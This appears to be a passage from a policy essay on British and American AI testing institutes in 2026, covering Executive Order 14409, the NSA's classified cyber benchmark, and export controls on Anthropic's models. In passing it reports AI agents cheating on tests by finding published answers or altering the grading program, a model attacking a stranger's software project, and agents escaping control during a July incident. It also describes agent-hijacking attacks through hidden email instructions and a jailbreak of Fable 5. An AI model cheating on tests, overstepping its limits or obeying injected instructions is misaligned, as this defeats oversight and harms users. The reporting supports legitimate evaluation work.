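By late 2026 AISI was advising the government chiefly about loss of control. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript, in which the directors say that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, which appears to be speeding up development. They are "highly uncertain" but believe that AI's abilities could grow "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

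AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, connects this concern with the institute's work on misuse. It explains that faster AI research could bring dangerous cyber and biological abilities sooner and leave testers too little time to develop safeguards. In principle, AI systems might eventually do most or all of the work of building their successors. The paper adds that progress could also slow down.

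Burnham called AISI a "global asset" and gave it the new tasks of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offering other governments its expertise. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles that he wants countries to agree on. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in, which is close to a definition of alignment. The others concern openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and keeping AI useful to the public and out of the hands of bad actors.

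The funding is more firmly tied to conventional security. Burnham's office announced 500 million pounds for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to AISI or to alignment. The government had pressing reasons to spend on defence. A cyberattack had just hit the ministry that pays pensions and benefits, and Burnham told MPs that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If most of the money goes to stopping such attacks, alignment could receive a smaller share of government spending on AI risks even as AISI's alignment work continues to grow.

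## American model testing moves behind classification

Britain's institute kept publishing after it became a security body, and its work on misalignment grew. The American institute had less money and a mandate that did not mention misalignment. In June 2026 an executive order also gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models need special handling, using tests the public cannot see.

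### A new mandate for the US institute

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's initial budget as $10 million in March 2024, less than a third of what Britain's Alignment Project alone had raised two years later.

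Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's AI order the same day. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. Peter Kyle had used national security to explain the British institute's purpose, but Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure.

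NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks under its newer name, and they are much the same as those SSTI reported at the time. The centre helps companies develop voluntary standards and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and coordinates testing with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. Abroad, it opposes regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies and works for US "dominance" of technical standards.

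The list does not mention misalignment. The closest item is the task of looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but that covers only adversaries' systems. An AI programming assistant that secretly sabotages its user's code is dangerous whether a Chinese or an American company trained it. The mandate does not forbid CAISI to look for such behaviour in American models, and the words "such as" leave room for other risks. Misalignment is also easier to describe as a demonstrable risk than it was in 2025, because in July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project.

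In a March 2026 presentation to its advisers, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, making AI use secure, and protecting AI from adversaries. The presentation also listed NIST's tasks under the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025. These included removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on managing AI risk, and testing Chinese models for "alignment" with the Communist Party's talking points, which is unrelated to alignment in the technical sense.

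The change of government explains most of this. The administration disliked regulation and the previous government's social priorities, and deleting climate change from a risk guide serves no security purpose. The focus on China fits a threat-based framing better. Tight budgets probably mattered too, since CIO Dive reported in 2025 that proposed cuts and the departure of key staff had raised doubts about NIST's capacity, but they cannot explain which subjects the centre kept.

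CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

### Alignment work under other names

CAISI has nevertheless studied some misaligned behaviour, publishing research on how AI agents cheat in tests. An agent asked to break into a practice server and retrieve a hidden password might instead find a published solution on the web, or alter the program that marks its answer. This is a mild form of misalignment, because the agent gets a high score by means the tester did not intend.

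CAISI treats cheating mainly as a measurement problem because it inflates scores and makes comparisons between models unreliable. It does have those effects, but how researchers classify cheating affects what they do next. Someone who wants accurate scores can block the agent's web access and rerun the test. An alignment researcher would also ask why the agent cheated and whether it takes similar shortcuts in real work. AISI's researchers asked that kind of question about Mythos 5.

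CAISI has also tested for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, an email might contain a line telling the user's AI assistant to forward her files to a stranger. CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It later built a system that tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. The amount of searching needed to defeat a model is a measure of its resistance. NIST says ordinary tests, which use a fixed set of attacks, often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

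Hijacking fits a security mandate easily because it involves an attacker. It is also relevant to alignment, because an assistant that obeys a stranger's email is no longer doing what its user wants. CAISI published improved code for its earlier tests, so outsiders could use them.

The third example is guidance on incidents. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The report covers attacks on AI systems, as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions", a phrase that could also describe misalignment. CAISI has separately issued practices for handling incidents while companies train and test models, the stage at which AISI lost control of its agents in July.

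These projects show that alignment-related work can continue in an institution that does not use the word "alignment", but they are much narrower than AISI's programme. None of them funds outside researchers to study honesty or oversight, and none appears to examine why models develop undesirable behaviour in training.

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed such agreements with the old institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and said that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the new mandate. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

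Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write malware may still be capable of it, and testers need to find out what a thief or a clever user could get from it. According to the March presentation, companies also waive their terms of service so that CAISI can try to defeat a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues had asked companies to give independent researchers similar protection.

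In return, the government keeps the results confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Some of the secrecy around American models therefore comes from commercial confidentiality and is older than the security mandate.

The May agreements added support for testing in classified environments. Staff from other agencies could take part through TRAINS, a task force on AI and national security. Its members included the NSA, the Pentagon, the NIH and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, but CAISI chaired it, so a civilian standards agency still coordinated this work in the spring of 2026.

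### Why Mythos alarmed officials

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave only a limited group of companies access to the model, so that they could repair their software.

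Officials had two concerns. A model that finds flaws this quickly can overwhelm the people who have to fix them, since companies need time to write patches and small hospitals or water utilities may take months to install them. Anthropic's lead was also unlikely to last, so a rival company or foreign government with fewer scruples about using such a model might soon have one. The treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger.

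The threat had therefore grown before the rules changed. AISI's tests, which did not rely on the company's claims, also support this conclusion.

In May, Trump withdrew an executive order that the White House had prepared, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (Washington Times, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government's request for access to companies' models before release was cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the signed order. Concern about foreign competition thus weakened the controls on companies, though officials cited the national interest to justify both the order and its weakening.

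### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The purpose section of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praises the administration for cutting regulation and says that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but introduces "new national security considerations". It presents the United States, its systems and its lead in AI as what needs protecting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the same aims of better cyber defence, protected infrastructure and continued leadership. The order refers to threats and adversaries, whereas Biden's referred mostly to risks.

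Section 2, on defence, directs agencies to protect military and civilian networks and to help local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks obtain good tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also creates the clearinghouse for software flaws. Under another clause, the White House budget office is to look for grant money that could go to people developing AI that detects flaws. This is the only research funding the order mentions, and none of it is for alignment.

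Section 3 of the order gives the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to create a *classified benchmarking process*, meaning a secret set of tests and rules for scoring them. The NSA acts for the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) acts for Homeland Security. The tests assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a certain threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*, a term the order does not otherwise define.

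The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The term could refer to choosing the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. NIST's director is consulted on the design of the process but isn't listed among those consulted on the determination. The order never mentions CAISI. It put the NSA in charge and made NIST, CAISI's parent agency, one of several advisers, a little over two months after NIST had described the NSA as one member of a task force that CAISI chaired.

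Section 3 then calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government jointly choose which partners get early access. The purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and better defence of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for choosing the partners.

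The 30 days come before the model's release to these partners, who may have it for some time before the public does. Thirty days may be enough to run a fixed set of hacking tests, but it is a short time to find out why a model behaves badly. AISI needed almost three months after the July incident to publish its investigation of Mythos 5.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, not any powers they may have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

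Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or commit related crimes. This does little when a model breaks into a computer without being instructed to, because perhaps no one intended the crime. Section 5 contains standard legal terms, including one that prevents outsiders from suing to enforce the order.

### What the secret benchmark leaves out

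The benchmark covers a narrower range of risks than CAISI's own mandate does.

| Risk | NSA's classified benchmark | CAISI's unclassified mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No | Yes |
| Hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models | No | Yes |
| Misalignment in American models | No | Not named |
| Bias, privacy and civil liberties | No | No |

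*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the finished tests measure offensive cyber abilities, as the order required.

A model's abilities are also different from its tendencies. Suppose one model can break into almost any network but does so only when an authorized tester asks, while another is a mediocre hacker but regularly lies to its users about whether it has finished their work. The benchmark would flag the honest model and miss the dishonest one. Tests of ability and tendency are still related, because a misaligned model can do more damage if it hacks well. A cyber threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but a poor way to decide which ones are safe.

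The order does not prohibit the government from testing a covered model for misalignment during the 30 days, but the public may never hear of any such tests. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the order, does address something close to alignment. It requires that AI systems adopted by the national security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement protects the government as a customer but does not extend to models that only businesses and the public use.

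### The instruction to stop publishing

Within about two weeks of the order, press reports said the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. His office published the full letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

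Budd argued for openness on security grounds, without attacking the order or the NSA's role. He said that published tests help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid them. His argument shows that officials who accept a threat can still disagree about whether secrecy is the right response, as Inman and the university cryptographers did.

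It is hard to tell how far the instruction went. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November, said that the "tiny" division had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list of the centre's output includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI must have published that assessment after the order, and almost certainly after the instruction. The list also includes an item on joint work with AISI, the guidance on incidents, and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

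On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, NIST released draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February 2027. *Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from using AI. A tester could measure it by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory task, letting only one group use a model, and comparing their results. This is mainly a way to study misuse, and inviting comments is a normal, open procedure for NIST.

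The list suggests that the centre has a policy of publishing guidance and assessments of Chinese models but little about American ones. The claim that it has stopped publishing is therefore too broad. CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by May, but NIST has described only a few in public.

Promises of confidentiality to companies could innocently explain the secrecy about American models. No such promise covers Z.ai, which lets anyone download the models in question. The Action Plan had also told NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. Still, the result suits a government that sees AI as a contest with China. Readers learn much less about the weaknesses of the American models most of them use than about those of foreign models.

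### A newer name and an informal chain of command

The centre now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed Trump's statement in late September 2026 that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), and had little to do with the centre's work. Trump also supported self-regulation by the industry. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. NIST now applies the word to AI in general, though researchers normally reserve it for systems far more capable than people.

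The centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and the report describes concern about the centre's independence. This change is less visible but may matter more, and it is the kind of change in routine that researchers using Bigo's approach to securitization look for. But White House control differs from control by security agencies, and a president might also seek it to protect AI companies from embarrassment.

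### The framework nobody can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House kept the framework private even though only its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

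In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The official did not say which companies were taking part. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

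The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the president's science office handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the pages were so heavily blacked out that they showed little of interest beyond the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, told him that secret terms and criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the national cyber director's office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

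The growing cyber threat explains the classified tests much better than it explains this refusal. An adversary might learn something useful from a list of test attacks, but seems to have less to gain from knowing how a company applies for review, how long officials have to answer, or whether a developer can appeal. The administration may have other motives, such as keeping its options open in talks with companies or avoiding the appearance of regulating an industry it has promised to leave alone.

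### How much needs to be secret

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, opposes the arrangement but gives the main argument for a classified benchmark, which is that an adversary who could study the tests might work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. There are two other good reasons for secrecy. Publishing tests based on unpatched flaws would show attackers how to exploit those flaws, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them or train it to fail.

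These reasons apply to the test questions and much less to the rules around them. A university keeps its exams secret but tells students the subject, who marks the exams and what happens if they fail. Publishing the exact threshold might be riskier, because a company could try to stay just below it and a foreign government could learn how strong American models are. The government could publish the procedure without the threshold.

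*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and that small companies, academics and journalists cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. It adds that some of a model's own developers may not learn how it scored if they lack security clearances, and that the people who defend American power stations and banks may not learn either. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and keep records that courts or outside experts can eventually examine.

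The order does not suspend the law on freedom of information requests, so Hickok goes too far in saying that nobody can use them to get the criteria or results. Protect Democracy did obtain records, though mostly useless ones. Car safety is also an imperfect comparison, because publishing crash test details does not help anyone cause a crash. The objection about consistency is more serious, because if the NSA treated two similar models differently, each developer might know its own result, but no outsider could compare the two results.

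Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust an American spy agency to certify AI systems. Their distrust seems likely, particularly because the NSA has an interest in the abilities it measures. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous if criminals get it, but it could also help the NSA break into foreign networks. The agency faced the same conflict when it decided how long to keep the flaw behind EternalBlue secret. It eventually lost that tool, which supports the Congressional Research Service's warning that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract thieves.

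In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticized the order on narrower grounds. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. The order also lets officials and companies choose trusted partners without published criteria, so an organization cannot tell whether it qualifies.

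Liu proposes to keep the benchmark classified and add an outside assessor. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres, nonprofits that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

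This proposal is practical because it asks the government to give up very little. An assessor could notice that a test was badly designed or that two models with similar scores had been treated differently. But these centres get much of their income from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies. The Clipper chip is a discouraging precedent, since an outsider found the flaw that its official reviewers had not reported.

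The proposal also would not change what the benchmark covers. An outside assessor could confirm that the NSA measures hacking accurately without asking whether anyone should also measure honesty. Hansen and Nissenbaum's idea of technification applies here. Once officials define a dangerous model as one that scores above a cyber threshold, deciding which models are dangerous looks like a technical task for people with clearances. But the decision to test only for cyber ability was political, and people without clearances can debate it.

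### What Congress could change

The voluntary design has weaknesses that legislation could address. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer may decline to take part, the secret criteria may cover too few models, or 30 days may be too short to find a problem. Companies that do take part may have to answer more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

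The Service named two proposals in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require developers to evaluate certain AI systems before deployment. It mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and would revive government interest in a subject that CAISI's mandate leaves out. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment, and security testing of frontier models. Neither proposal, as the Service describes it, would declassify the NSA's benchmark or add misalignment to it.

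Congress could also make smaller changes. It could give CAISI its own legal mandate and budget, so that the White House could not so easily order it to stay silent. Or it could require the NSA to publish how many models it has tested and how many it has designated. The government's process for disclosing software flaws eventually produced a similar count. An adversary could not learn from these figures which attacks the tests contain.

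## Who is allowed to test the newest AI models

Executive Order 14409 did not require a licence to release AI models, but ten days after President Trump signed it, his administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from its two newest models. Over the next four months, US officials reportedly began approving which companies could use new models, and asked two developers to withhold their models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had reviewed them.

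### The June order against foreign users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners, called Project Glasswing, to use in defending computer systems. Before the launch, AISI, the US government and private testers had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

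On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) identifies the sender as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

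The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and persuaded it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models. Several of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from help they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and most of what the public knows about the episode comes from the company.

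Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5.

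The order was unusually broad because it covered citizens of close allies, whereas the rules on dangerous germs bar only citizens of a short list of countries. If Anthropic had been able to identify users' nationalities, a Canadian doctoral student in California would have lost access while her American classmates kept theirs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If companies build such controls, a future order could exclude only foreigners, and fewer Americans would have a reason to object.

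The growing cyber threat explains why officials were nervous, but it doesn't explain the procedure well. As the Brennan Center pointed out, the directive came before the government could have set up the testing process it had just announced. Some people suspected that Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon played a part, but the administration's allies denied this. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

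### Approved partners

While Fable 5 was still switched off, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. They cited security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

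On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that such approval had become a general requirement (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had done the same for a similar programme called Daybreak, but both companies now needed the government to approve their lists under a programme named Gold Eagle. A White House official replied that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

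CNBC's account is more convincing, at least for Anthropic. The June order formally applied only to foreigners, yet the company said publicly that it had restored Mythos 5 to American organizations after the government approved. The arrangement may still be legally voluntary. But Anthropic had just lost its newest product for 19 days, and OpenAI had seen this happen, so neither company was in a good position to refuse.

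The partner programmes mainly serve people who defend computer systems or work in the life sciences. Someone who wants to study whether a model lies about its work has no obvious place in them.

### Britain loses its early access

AISI had been among the best-placed testers in the world. By September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, versions it never released, and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) stresses that timing matters because a company can still change its safeguards fairly easily before launch.

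On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, though the Financial Times reported that comparable American organizations had received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no reason, saying only that the model was available to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that British officials feared a "protectionist" trend among American developers. In public the Cabinet Office was polite and noted that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

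On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official giving a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that the administration had treated each earlier frontier model the same way. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly understood the request to cover these models too, though neither company confirmed that AISI had not received them.

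The request may not fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, because the company did so more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. Officials may have made the request before the model was withheld, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons. Ticong notes that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls after the July incident at AISI. Caution about AISI's network would be a respectable reason to withhold a model, but nobody has said it was the reason.

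The official's claim about a standing policy also calls for caution. AISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and it was testing Mythos 5 in July, when only selected American organizations could use that model. These facts fit the claim only if US agencies went first each time and left AISI enough time before the launch. If a company releases its model as soon as the American review ends, asking AISI to wait for that review leaves it no time to test the model before release.

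On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those developers. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, but the administration gave no public reason. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, connects the reversal with a softer American attitude to safety, since Trump's AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents.

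The interruption lasted 40 days counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, or 17 counting from Politico's report. Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 after 84 days, so a 40-day delay could cover almost half of a model's time as the company's newest. The investigation AISI published on 23 October included Mythos 5.1, so AISI did eventually get the model. By then it had been in use for over seven weeks.

### Why Britain could only ask

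AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies let it test theirs voluntarily, so when they stopped, the government could complain but had no requirement to enforce. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said such an institute "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing.

A British law requiring testing before a company sells a model in Britain would help, but less than it seems. Most developers would probably comply to keep their British customers. Such a law might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. If the US government imposed export controls while the British government demanded access, an American company would have to break one country's law or leave the British market.

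Indonesia had flu samples that other countries needed, whereas Britain's main asset is AISI's skill, which is useful to American developers and perhaps to the US government. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. This may be why lobbying worked. Brundage also called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was much more pessimistic. He called the episode "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and thought it "unserious" for Britain to base its AI strategy on AISI for more than two years.

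Politics may also explain the request. In its report on the reversal, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) recalled Trump's statement that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised at the United Nations to seek common international safety standards, while Trump wanted companies largely to police themselves. An administration that disliked foreign regulation might have restricted AISI even without a cyber threat. The official's remark about American companies fits that motive at least as well as a worry about hackers. Still, this was hardly a settled campaign against the institute, since the request concerned the order of testing and officials withdrew it within weeks.

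### Everyone else

Most researchers have no minister to lobby for them. The table shows who could use the two September models.

| Group | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected US organizations | Yes | Yes, some before launch |
| AISI | Yes | Only after launch |
| EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Yes | No, as of September |
| Universities and civil society groups | Yes, as ordinary customers | Only if they become approved partners |
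| Users in smaller states such as the United Arab Emirates | Yes, where Anthropic sells it | No, as of September |

This is better than total exclusion. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying that the two "are the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". A university researcher without a clearance can therefore study much of the newest model's character through an ordinary account. She can measure how often it flatters users, invents test results or changes its answer under pressure, and publish what she finds.

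Fable 5's safeguards interfere with research on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. When they blocked one, the system notified the user and sent the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A researcher testing whether Fable 5 would sabotage security software might therefore receive some answers from Opus 4.8. If she discarded those answers, she would lose data on the tasks that mattered most to her study. She also couldn't repeat AISI's investigation of Mythos 5, which relied on access that ordinary customers lack.

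Some independent evaluators do get access by invitation. Anthropic had private organizations test Fable 5 before launch, and AISI gave METR the records of the July incident. Anthropic also opened a programme for any security researcher to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. These arrangements are useful, but the company or the institute chooses who takes part or what they may look for.

Outsiders have more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without permission. The US government's pre-release review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). A laboratory in Nairobi can examine the inner workings of an open-weight model as closely as one in London, if it can afford the computers. Its findings may not apply to closed models, which companies train differently and which are generally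 more capable.

In June, AISI also released part of its evaluation software and a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. It signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. Smaller states can learn about closed models through such partnerships, but only while AISI itself has access. ENISA negotiated directly with Anthropic for months before it could begin testing Mythos 5, which Mythos 5.1 had replaced by then.

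### Two wider forums

Governments had already created a body through which their institutes could work together, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes did. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union.

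The members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later they published a list of good practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST describes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Shared methods make results from different countries easier to compare, which helps research on both alignment and cyber security. But members also need models to test, and the announcement doesn't give them access to any. NIST also states that CAISI takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is an odd purpose for a scientific forum, though it may have helped keep the United States in it.

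The other forum was a domestic consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups, which NIST set up in February 2024 to help its new AI Safety Institute write guidelines and develop tests. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, removing mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and asking them to work on reducing "ideological bias". The revision came three months before the institute became CAISI, and the change of government explains it better than security framing does. Membership had given outsiders a say in how the government tests AI, but no right to test unreleased models themselves.

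### Fewer testers or better evidence

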